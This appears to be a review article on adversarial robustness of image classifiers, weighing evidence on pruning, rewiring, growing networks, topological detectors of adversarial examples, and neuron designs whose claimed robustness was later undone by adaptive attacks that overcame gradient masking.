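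Combining two networks can preserve more clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and a standard classifier, has the highest clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking, at 95.2%. More training data also helps. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the clean accuracy of WRN-70-16 rose from 86.3% to 91.8% with a million generated images and to 93.3% with 50 million. Their redesign of the network never changed clean accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

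## Does it help to thin out or rewire a network's connections?

Some researchers change which of a network's units are connected. Removing connections, called pruning, makes a network smaller, and several studies report that it also makes the network more robust. The best sparse networks are nearly as robust as the full networks they replace, and more robust than ordinary small networks with the same number of parameters, but nearly all of their robustness comes from adversarial training.

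### Damage to the network and changes to the input

In research on sparse networks, "robustness" can mean either that a network keeps working after losing some of its connections or that it gives the same answer when an attacker alters the input. A network can have either property without the other.

A classifier that still works after losing connections can be easy to attack, and one that resists attack can depend on a single connection, as two invented classifiers show. The first adds up 1,000 input values, each of which is +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, so its score is +100 or −100. If it loses a random half of its connections, the score is still +50 or −50, but an attacker can reverse its answer by moving every value by slightly more than 0.1. The second classifier has one connection, to a value that is +1 or −1. It stops working if that connection is cut, but an attacker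 has to move the value by more than 1 to reverse its answer.

In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) studied damage of the first kind. Their network passes small images, such as handwritten digits, through three layers of 1,000 units. Each layer has only 1% of the possible connections to the layer before it, so the three layers have about 28,000 connections in total instead of 2.8 million. A fully connected final layer produces the class scores.

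Training changes the wiring in each pass through the data. Backpropagation first adjusts the weights of the existing links. The program then deletes a fixed fraction of the links, those with the smallest weights, and can also remove units that no longer lie on any route from input to output. Finally, it adds new links until each layer has as many as before. One version places them at random, while the other uses a link-prediction rule called CH3L3, which picks the most likely missing links given the current wiring. The CH3L3 version needs fewer passes, but both reach about the same accuracy.

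After training, Sulyok and colleagues damaged the networks and measured accuracy again without retraining.

| Damage | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removing the weakest links first | Little loss until about 80% are gone |
| Removing links at random | Steady fall, reaching the minimum at about 80% |
| Removing the strongest links first | Collapse within the first few percent |
| Shuffling weights or adding noise to them | Fast fall |

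The "adversarial attack" that the abstract lists among the disturbances appears to mean removing the strongest links first. None of the tests alters an image, so the results provide no evidence about adversarial examples. They also don't show that sparse networks tolerate damage better than dense ones, because the tests compare only the two regrowth rules.

### Sparse networks without adversarial training

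There is a theoretical reason to expect pruning to help against altered inputs. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) prove that the gradient of a ReLU network's class score with respect to an input value is a sum over active paths, the chains of links that carry a signal from that input to the score. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Pruning leaves fewer paths, and so fewer terms in the sum.

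However, a path's contribution to the gradient can be positive or negative. If two paths contribute +3.0 and −2.9, the gradient is 0.1, and deleting the second raises it to 3.0. Pruning reduces the gradient only if the deleted paths mostly reinforce the others. When Goibert and colleagues pruned a small digit classifier, moderate pruning of about 67% seemed to work best against PGD.

Other experimental support is weak. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) discuss an early study which found that pruning improved robustness without adversarial training, but note that it used only FGSM. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% of their weights removed are "substantially more robust" than dense ones under FGSM and PGD on two image datasets. However, the dense networks were trained differently, so sparsity may not be the cause, and gradient masking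 can make both attacks fail.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect harm. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that are easy to compress because a few units or a few directions dominate each layer. A layer stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. Suppose a layer has 100 singular values, all equal to 1. The square root of the sum of their squares, a common measure of a layer's total weight, is 10. If training concentrates the same total equally in four directions, each has a singular value of 5. An attacker who pushes the input along one of those directions gets five times the effect.

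This harm comes from training that concentrates the weight, including training meant to make later pruning easy. Pruning after training does not cause it by itself, because setting the small singular values to zero leaves the largest one unchanged. Barsbey and colleagues report that the harm persists under adversarial training and contributes to universal adversarial perturbations. Their theory covers the removal of whole units or directions, so it applies less directly to methods that remove scattered single weights. They also cite work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and extreme sparsity reduced it.

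### Pruning with attacks in mind

Most newer methods combine pruning with adversarial training. They look for a mask m, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep, and solve

min over m of Σ [ max over δ in S of L(m · θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the sum runs over the training images and m may contain at most k ones. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, removing 99% means that k is about 112,000. Nobody can check all the possible masks, so the methods approximate. HYDRA, for example, gives every weight an importance score, adjusts the scores using adversarial examples, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. HARP also learns how many weights each layer should keep.

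Piras and colleagues found 26 such methods, but the methods' designers had tested only nine of them with AutoAttack. Piras's team then ran AutoAttack on the methods with usable code. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two rows are simple baselines that remove the smallest weights.

| Method | Full network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
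| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Flying Bird, sparse from the start | none | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Smallest weights, same share per layer | not given | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Smallest weights, share adapted to each layer | not given | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |

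Every pruned network here is less robust than the full network it came from. HARP's result is still impressive, because it loses only 4 points of robust accuracy with 99% of its weights removed, and its clean accuracy rises from 81.3% to 83.1%. Pruning improved robustness in a few other settings. HYDRA gained 1 point at 90% sparsity on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and HARP gained 3.3 points at 90% on the house-number dataset SVHN. Piras and colleagues had trouble getting several methods to train on SVHN, so they base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

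The number of weights left in each layer matters a lot. Adapting it improved the simplest method by 7 points at 99% sparsity and let it beat MAD, a much more elaborate method, at all three sparsity levels. HARP and Flying Bird, the two most robust methods overall, both adjust this number for each layer.

RST leaves a network's random initial weights unchanged and uses adversarial examples only to choose which connections to keep, so any robustness it gains comes from the wiring. At 90% sparsity, a ResNet-18 had 60.9% clean accuracy and 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a VGG-16 reached 27.0% under AutoAttack. Both robust accuracies are above the near-zero level of standard training but far below that of adversarially trained weights. These figures come from Piras and colleagues, whose results were about 15 points below those originally published, so RST's true robustness may be higher.

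Removing scattered weights saves memory but barely speeds up the network on ordinary hardware. Removing whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one channel, also makes the network faster, but usually reduces robustness more. The best method for removing filters, TwinRep, kept 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with 90% of the weights removed.

Published scores for pruned networks were often too high. Piras and colleagues list eleven pruned ResNet-18 networks, seven with scattered weights removed and four with whole filters removed, whose original PGD scores exceed their AutoAttack scores by 1.7 to 6.4 points. Much of this gap is normal for adversarially trained networks, because AutoAttack is stronger than PGD. The ranking of the three leading pruning methods depends on the perturbation budget. Flying Bird was typically the most robust only near 8/255, while HARP did better at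 small budgets and HYDRA at large ones.

### Rewiring during adversarial training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced Flying Bird in *Sparsity Winning Twice*. It uses much the same cycle of deleting and regrowing links as Sulyok and colleagues' method, but trains on PGD examples. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the links with the smallest weights and adds an equal number where the gradient of the loss is largest. The new links start with a weight of zero, so they do not disturb what the network has already learned. A variant, Flying Bird+, also changes the total number of links, removing more when the network starts to overfit and adding more when learning stalls.

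Chen and colleagues compared their sparse networks with a small dense network that had the same number of parameters, a control that many pruning studies lack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, with 90% of ResNet-18's parameters removed. "Best" is the accuracy at the training checkpoint that did best on separate validation images, and "final" is the accuracy at the end of training.

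| Network | Best | Final | Arithmetic per image, relative to the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ResNet-18 | 51.1% | 43.6% | 100% |
| Small dense network | 46.8% | 45.5% | 3% |
| Random links | 47.1% | 45.0% | 10% |
| Random links, number per layer planned | 49.7% | 48.1% | 18% |
| Flying Bird | 51.0% | 48.1% | 18% |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.9% | 49.3% | 9% |

Flying Bird beats the small dense network by 4.2 points and almost matches the full network. Little of this lead comes from sparsity alone, since a randomly wired network is only 0.3 points better than the small dense one. Planning how many connections each layer gets adds 2.7 points. Flying Bird starts from that same plan, so the remaining 1.2 points come from rewiring during training.

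Flying Bird has as many parameters as the small dense network but does nearly six times as much arithmetic per image, because convolutions in the early layers reuse each weight at many positions. The extra arithmetic could explain part of its lead, but not all of it. Flying Bird+ does slightly less arithmetic than the randomly wired network and is still 3.8 points more robust.

Sparsity looks more helpful when networks are compared at the end of training than when each is compared at its best point. The full network loses 7.5 points late in training because it overfits to the adversarial examples, while the sparse networks lose less. The small dense network loses only 1.3 points, so having fewer parameters seems to be enough to limit the overfitting. If training stops at the best point, the full network is as robust as the sparse ones.

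The comparison with the small dense network uses PGD. At 90% sparsity, Piras and colleagues measured AutoAttack scores that were lower than the original PGD scores by 4.5 points for Flying Bird and 5.7 points for Robust Bird, a related method that fixes its connections early in training. If the small dense network lost a similar amount under AutoAttack, most of Flying Bird's lead would remain.

### Growing a network instead of pruning it

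*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) takes the opposite approach. It starts with a narrow network and widens it during adversarial training. Each of ResNet-18's eight blocks begins with a quarter of its usual internal width. At regular intervals, the method widens one block by about 15%, and ten steps bring a block to its normal width. The new channels' outgoing weights start at zero, so the network's outputs do not change when a block is widened.

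To choose which block to widen, GRAPE estimates how many independent directions each block's output uses on adversarial examples. It computes the singular values of the outputs, scales them to add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy. Four equal values give 4, while values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. GRAPE then divides this number by the block's current internal width and widens the block with the highest ratio.

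The full method also includes a stabilisation term that smooths the loss with respect to the network's weights. Ye and colleagues adapted this term from earlier work on adversarial training. They tested the method's parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Parameters, relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 100% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
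| Guided growth only | 75% | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Stabilisation only | 100% | 81.7% | 56.1% |
| Stabilisation, growth in fixed order | 100% | 82.5% | 56.5% |
| GRAPE: stabilisation and guided growth | 79% | 82.4% | 56.9% |

All five networks need about the same amount of arithmetic per image. GRAPE gains 5.2 points over ordinary adversarial training, but stabilisation alone provides 4.4 of them without changing the architecture. Growth adds another 0.9 points and cuts the number of parameters by a fifth.

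Ye and colleagues emphasise the network that grew in a fixed order, because its final architecture is exactly that of ResNet-18. They argue that its higher score shows that the path of growth matters as well as the final design. However, its score differs by only 0.5 points from that of stabilisation alone, which is the relevant comparison. This is no more than the usual variation between training runs that Valentim and colleagues found under AutoAttack. Establishing the effect would require repeated runs, and Ye and colleagues leave testing with AutoAttack to future work.

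### Measuring the wiring as a graph

Network scientists describe graphs with measures such as path length (the number of links between two nodes) and clustering (the extent to which a node's neighbours also link to one another). In a plain layered network, links run only between neighbouring layers, so every route from input to output has the same length. Clustering is zero because no three units can form a triangle. Neither measure can therefore correlate with robustness among such networks. The measures vary when a design includes connections that skip layers, but adding those connections can also change the network's size and how easily it trains.

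Density, the share of possible links that are present, often rises with a network's size, as it did in the cells that Guo and colleagues compared. Chen and colleagues separated density from size by comparing a small dense network, which has all its possible links, with a randomly wired network that has the same number of parameters but only a tenth of its possible links. The two differ by only 0.3 points under PGD, and by the same amount when both have 20% of the full network's parameters. For this network and dataset, density has almost no effect once size is held constant.

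The way a network is wired can still matter when its size is fixed. Planning each layer's connections brought gains, and Jung and colleagues found that wiring also mattered in architecture-search designs with standard training.

### Persistent homology on the graph of activations

Other research studies how strongly a particular image activates each of the network's connections. Each unit is a node in a graph, and the strength of a link is the absolute value of the product of the sending unit's activation and the link's weight, so every input produces its own graph. Persistent homology, a method from topology, summarises this graph by adding its links from strongest to weakest and recording when separate pieces appear and merge.

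A hypothetical network has inputs A, B and C, hidden units D and E, and output F. In the second input, C lowers E's activation instead of raising it, which weakens the signal from E to F.

| Link | Strength, first input | Strength, second input |
|---|---|---|
| A–D | 9 | 9 |
| B–E | 7 | 7 |
| D–F | 6 | 6 |
| C–E | 3 | 3 |
| E–F | 5 | 2 |

For the first input, the piece A–D appears at strength 9 and the piece B–E at 7. Unit F joins A–D at 6, and the link E–F connects the two pieces at 5. By convention, the older piece survives and the younger one "dies", so B–E has a birth of 7, a death of 5 and a lifetime of 2. For the second input, the pieces do not merge until strength 2, so the lifetime is 5. A persistence diagram plots each piece as a point given by its birth and death. The second input's diagram has a longer-lived separate piece, which means its signal is more fragmented.

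Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, used this method to detect adversarial examples on MNIST. They kept the strongest 1% of links in each layer and counted the links in the long-lived pieces. Adversarial images produced many more such links than ordinary digits. A threshold on the count correctly classified 96.9% of 900 images, half of which were adversarial. With larger perturbations that made the network confidently wrong, accuracy was 98.4%. The method depends heavily on the definition of "long-lived". Halving the minimum lifetime reduced accuracy on the first set to 81.6%.

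In their follow-up, *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks* (2019), Gebhart and Schrater offer an explanation. When a unit outputs zero, all its outgoing links vanish from the graph, and information about the input can be lost there. They call these gaps holes and argue that attackers push the features that identify the class into them. Topologists usually use "hole" to mean a loop or cavity, but the paper's experiments measure only connected pieces.

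The measurements show that misclassified images activate the network differently, but not that holes cause the errors. In one small digit classifier, the long-lived pieces contained an average of 1,825 units for ordinary images, 3,433 for images altered by PGD, and 3,387 for images with random noise added until the network misclassified them. A larger graph therefore seems to indicate an unusual image, whether or not an attacker made it.

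Gebhart and Schrater also trained a simple classifier, using only unaltered images, to predict the true class from the long-lived pieces. It recovered the original class of 56% to 97% of images altered by the three optimised attacks, depending on the network, dataset and attack. Much of the original class information evidently survives inside the network. This is less surprising for attacks that search for the smallest successful change, because they are not designed to disturb the activations more than necessary.

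### Under-optimised edges

Goibert and colleagues give a more specific account of where the signal goes. They suggest that ordinary images mainly use links that training has strengthened, while adversarial examples also use links that training has barely changed. They call these links under-optimised edges and identify them by the growth in the size of the weight,

|final weight| − |initial weight|

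A link that goes from 0.05 to 0.60 has grown by 0.55 and counts as well optimised, while one that goes from 0.30 to 0.32 has grown by only 0.02. The detector keeps the links that grew least, from 2.5% of links in a small digit classifier to 30% in selected layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. It then computes a persistence diagram for each image and flags diagrams that differ from those of ordinary images. The detector learns only from ordinary images, so it does not depend on examples of a particular attack.

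Goibert and colleagues measure detection by the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. On SVHN, under PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), their detector scored 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. On CIFAR-100, both detectors could barely recognise examples from two subtler attacks.

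Detection worked better with under-optimised edges than with well-optimised ones, which supports the idea that under-optimised edges carry useful information about attacks. This does not establish that removing them would make a network robust. Goibert and colleagues tested pruning on only one small digit classifier under PGD, and in the adversarial pruning benchmark, removing weights from larger networks usually lowers robust accuracy.

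### Would the detectors survive an adaptive attack?

The designers of these detectors did not test them against adaptive attacks. Gebhart and Schrater wrote in 2017 that they "cannot envision a white-box attack" that would do their method much harm, but they did not try to build one. Goibert and colleagues used PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a black-box attack and transferred examples. These all target only the classifier, so they do not test whether an attacker could fool the detector as well. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017 with attacks designed to fool both.

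An adaptive attack is fairly easy to design. The weights are fixed after training, so the activation graph depends only on the activations. An attacker can imitate the activations of a natural image from another class, using the feature-matching method that Tramèr and colleagues describe. If the activations matched exactly, the two graphs and their persistence diagrams would be identical, and the detector could not tell the images apart. An attacker could also target the diagram directly, because each birth or death is the strength of one link and so usually has a gradient that the attacker can follow. It is an open question how close either attack could come within the usual perturbation budget. Until someone tries, the reported detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

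## Do unusual neurons and internal dynamics resist attack without adversarial training?

The units in most neural networks add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a simple function such as ReLU. Some researchers have changed the unit, or how its value evolves while the network processes an image, often using biological neurons as the model. Several of these designs scored well against standard attacks without adversarial training, but attacks built for three of them (saturating networks, k-winners-take-all networks and a multi-resolution ensemble) then cut robust accuracy to below 9%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the newest design, a network of coupled oscillators. The true figure must be lower, because adversarial examples made on an ordinary network reduce accuracy to 70.59%.

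### Saturating networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Nayebi and Ganguli took up the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A sigmoid activation function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), is steep near z = 0 and almost flat far from it. A unit in the flat part is saturated, which means that small changes to its input hardly affect its output. Nayebi and Ganguli pushed units into the flat parts with a training penalty, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives as

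λ · Σ d(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the input to the activation function of unit i, d(hᵢ) is the distance from hᵢ to the nearest point where the function is flat, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A ReLU is flat below zero, so its penalty is the amount by which hᵢ exceeds zero.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge trained their own small saturated networks and attacked them (*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, 2017).

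| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, standard training | 98.0% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, standard training | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Ordinary FGSM failed on the saturated sigmoid network because the computer had rounded the gradient to zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left these images unchanged. On the remaining images, which had nonzero gradients, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

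To get a usable gradient, Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep, computed the FGSM perturbation on this softened network, and tested it on the original. For a unit with z = 40, the output rounds to 1 and the computed slope is 0. If the attacker multiplies z by 0.1, the output barely changes, to 0.98, but the slope becomes about 0.002, which is enough to give the right sign. In the ReLU network, the final class probabilities had saturated instead, as in the ballot-paper classifiers, and scaling down the last layer's scores fixed the problem.

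Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that their attack would work on the original networks, but a single gradient step defeated their copies. A saturated sigmoid behaves much like a step function, flat on either side of a sharp jump, and the gradient on the flat part gives no information about how close the jump is.

### Keeping only the k largest activations

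In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to spoil the gradient. They wanted a network "whose adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated". Their activation function, k-WTA, keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. They choose k as a fixed share of the layer's width, so with a share of 0.1, a layer with 1,000 outputs keeps 100.

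Suppose a layer has two outputs, 2.00 and 1.99, and k is 1, so only the larger output is kept. The next layer multiplies the first output by +5 and the second by −5, so the result is 10. If a perturbation raises the second output by 0.02, that output is kept instead and the result jumps to −10.05. The gradient at the original point doesn't reflect this jump, because the second output has no effect on the result until it becomes the larger one.

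Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer, almost any small change to the input alters the set of winners. They argue that training still works because the loss changes much more smoothly with the network's weights than with the input. They also expected BPDA, the attack that substitutes a smooth function for a step that lacks useful gradients, to fail because the attacker would need a substitute at every layer and the errors would accumulate.

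Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA as one of their thirteen defences because it would have contradicted the accepted view if a defence could work by masking gradients. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Plots showed that this happened because the loss is flat over tiny regions separated by jumps, with several jumps within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range.

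At each of 100 steps, their final attack averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image, rather than using the gradient at the image itself. The points were typically 8/255 away per colour value. This smooths out the jumps and recovers the overall slope. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. The original figures are the lowest that Xiao and colleagues found with several attacks.

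| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original tests | Robust accuracy, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | |
| Standard | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The robustness claimed for k-WTA without adversarial training was modest, and the network turned out to have none. The last row is worse for the defence. Adversarial training makes a ReLU network robust, but it failed to do so when k-WTA replaced ReLU, presumably because PGD could no longer find good training examples.

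The attack needs two million gradients per image, so k-WTA does make attacks require a lot of computation. But adversarial examples still exist within the same perturbation limit as before.

In the original paper, Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that needs no gradient from the defended network, using adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained VGG-19. With standard training, k-WTA kept 62.6% accuracy, compared with 18.9% for ReLU. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this attacker weak because it could neither query the network nor train a substitute on the full training set. Tramèr and colleagues add that even two copies of one architecture can develop very different internal representations, and that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A network can therefore have 62.6% accuracy on transferred examples and 0% against an attack designed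 for it.

### Stable differential equations

A residual block adds a correction to its input, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ). This is also one step, of length 1, of the simplest numerical method for solving the differential equation dx/dt = f(x). In a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, the network learns f, and a numerical solver follows the equation from input to output. In a stable system, trajectories that start close together stay close together, so a stable neural ODE might keep the trajectory of an altered image near that of the original.

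Yifei Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed such a network and called it SONet. Each block evolves two sets of values, x and z:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

W is the table of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, σ is an increasing activation function, and γ is a small damping factor. The system is stable because it uses the same weights twice with opposite signs. Without σ and the damping, the equations describe a rotation, which preserves distances. If x and z are single numbers and W is 1, every point circles the origin, and two points that start 0.1 apart remain 0.1 apart. Under dx/dt = x, by contrast, a gap of 0.1 grows to 2.0 by time 3.

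Yifei Huang and colleagues proved that the change in a block's output stays within any chosen tolerance if the input change is small enough, however long the equation runs. The theorem doesn't specify how small the input change must be. It could therefore hold for a network that fails at a budget of 8/255, so it does not certify robustness.

In the first experiments, a residual network with only its first layer replaced by a stable block seemed to perform very well with standard training. It had 91.57% clean accuracy and 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255. A comparable network adversarially trained with TRADES had 76.29% and 45.24%, respectively.

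They then traced the cause to the solver. Their solvers adapt the step size, taking long steps where the estimated error is within a tolerance and shorter ones elsewhere. With a loose tolerance, the computed gradient can be far from the true slope. A simplified case is dx/dt = −x from time 0 to 1, where the exact answer is about 0.37 times the starting value x. One step of length 1 gives x − x = 0 for every x, so the gradient is zero. Two steps of length 0.5 give 0.25x. If a solver takes one step when x is below 1 and two when it is above, an attacker just below 1 finds a gradient of zero, even though a tiny increase in x would make the output jump from 0 to about 0.25.

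Yifei Huang and colleagues report that adaptive solvers protect against PGD but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss gives more reliable gradients, or SPSA. SPSA uses no gradients from the network and instead estimates the slope by comparing the outputs for pairs of random perturbations. They conclude that the robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

A 2021 design by Kang and colleagues, which Habibi and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own, also requires the equation to have stable equilibria, resting points that nearby trajectories move towards. The SONet experiments did not test this design, but they suggest that a test should include a solver with fixed small steps and an attack that needs no gradients.

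### Random winners

The highest AutoAttack score claimed for any of these designs is 82.60%, from Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*. They used adversarial training, so the result would not show that a design can do without it. But the score is 7 points higher than that of the leading model on RobustBench, and they used a much smaller network and no extra data.

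Their network divides each layer into small blocks of competing units. In each block, one winner passes on its value and the others output zero. The network draws the winner at random, and units with larger values are more likely to win. For two units with values 2 and 1, the chances are

e² / (e² + e¹) = 73%  and  e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 27%

so the block outputs (2, 0) on about three passes out of four and (0, 1) on the rest. In a convolutional layer, a separate draw takes place at every position in the image.

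The table compares this network with a ReLU network. Both are WideResNet-34-10s trained in the same way on PGD examples. All perturbation budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | ReLU | Random winners |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.8% | 84.3% |
| AutoAttack | not given | 82.6% |
| Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, 20 draws per gradient | not given | 79.0% |

Panousis and colleagues suggest that the design works because different paths through the network "obstruct the adversary". This describes stochastic gradients, which an attacker can counter by averaging over enough draws. Panousis and colleagues averaged over 20 draws and called the loss of accuracy negligible, but 20 may be far too few. If each block has two units, a layer with 160 channels at 32 by 32 positions makes about 82,000 random choices per image, and the network has dozens of layers. The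 attack on k-WTA averaged 20,000 gradients, even though k-WTA isn't random.

The rise in clean accuracy is also suspicious, because adversarial training normally lowers it. Here it ended up almost 7 points above the ReLU network's. The randomness may have weakened the PGD examples during training too, so that the network effectively trained on nearly clean images. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in a similar way.

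An adaptive attack could remove the randomness from the backward pass by replacing the random winner with each unit's average output, which is its value times its chance of winning (1.46 and 0.27 in the example above). This function is smooth and needs no sampling. An even simpler test would be to repeat the averaged attack with 200 and then 2,000 draws. If accuracy kept falling, the published figure would be too high. Defences that add controlled noise to the input can have a mathematical guarantee, but there is no such proof for random winners.

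This network ranks first on Papers With Code 2's community leaderboard, *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, more than 14 points ahead of the best entry from any other paper. The ranking is not independent evidence, because the site repeats the accuracy that the paper reports. RobustBench does not provide independent evidence either, because it excludes randomised networks like this one.

Jiang and Zhang (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking*, use randomness more openly to mislead attackers. Their networks are built from spiking neurons, which accumulate input over time and fire when the total passes a threshold. During training, Jiang and Zhang add random noise to each neuron's total. Afterwards they replace the noise with a sine function of the total, fitted so that each layer fires in nearly the same pattern but has different gradients. This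 is meant to make an attacker follow the gradients of "fake" neurons.

On CIFAR-10, a spiking ResNet-18 with ordinary neurons kept 5.8% accuracy under five steps of PGD at 8/255. The noisy version kept 21.7% and the sine version 57.1%, even when the attacker knew which neuron the network used. But five steps are very few, and an attacker who knows about the sine function could avoid its gradient by using the noisy network for the backward pass, since the sine version imitates that network layer by layer.

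### A multi-resolution ensemble

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*. It gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and collects predictions from intermediate layers as well as the last one. The idea is that a perturbation that fools the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact. A voting rule combines the predictions so that a few fooled layers can't dominate. Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

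Attacks on the defence also produced perturbations that looked to people like the target class. This counted in its favour, because one would expect such perturbations from a network that relies on the same features as people do.

Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr broke the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the random noise and the voting rule both caused severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on the CIFAR-10 version they tested, and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. A model can therefore have perturbations that make sense to a person without being robust.

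### Oscillating neurons

In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) replaced ordinary units with oscillators that influence one another. They presented the model, AKOrN, at ICLR 2025 and studied its robustness as well as its ability to find objects in images and solve Sudoku puzzles.

The starting point is the Kuramoto model from physics, which describes how coupled oscillators, such as flashing fireflies, fall into step. Each oscillator has an angle θᵢ that changes at the rate

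dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The first term, ωᵢ, is the oscillator's own speed. The second pulls its angle towards the angles of oscillators j with positive coupling Jᵢⱼ and away from the angles of those with negative coupling.

AKOrN generalises the angle to an arrow xᵢ of length 1 in N dimensions. With N = 2, the arrow is the hand of a clock. A layer updates all its arrows several times:

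Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj( cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ )

xᵢ ← the arrow xᵢ + γΔxᵢ, rescaled to length 1

The term Ωᵢxᵢ turns each arrow at a speed learned for that arrow. The vector cᵢ comes from the image or the previous layer and pulls the arrow in a fixed direction. The sum adds the pulls of the other arrows. Proj removes the part of the total pull that points along xᵢ, leaving only the part that turns the arrow. The step size γ is learned.

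For example, suppose an arrow at (1, 0) has no speed of its own and the total pull on it is (1, 1), at 45°. Proj removes the part of the pull along the arrow and leaves (0, 1). With γ = 0.5, the arrow moves to (1, 0.5), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.89, 0.45), an angle of about 27°. After the last update, the layer computes weighted sums of the arrows and passes on the lengths of those sums, so its output depends on the angles between the arrows.

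Habibi and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect robustness. If a perturbation disturbs only some of the oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back into agreement.

Miyato and colleagues trained their networks on clean images only and ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Because the oscillator networks start from random vectors, the team averaged gradients over random draws of those vectors.

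| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Repeated convolutions without oscillators | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| AKOrN, convolutions, N = 2 | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| AKOrN, convolutions and attention, N = 2 | 91.2% | 51.6% |
| AKOrN, convolutions and attention, N = 4 | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Separate test: AKOrN, N = 2 | 84.6% | 64.9% |
| Separate test: the same without Proj | 89.9% | 0.1% |

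In the comparisons at the bottom, moving from two dimensions to four removes all the robustness. Leaving out the projection does too, even though the arrows still keep length 1. Miyato and colleagues call the network "robust by design" but say that they do not understand the effect of the number of dimensions, N, and that it needs more experimental and mathematical analysis. They also show that with N = 2 the arrows fluctuate noisily from one update to the next.

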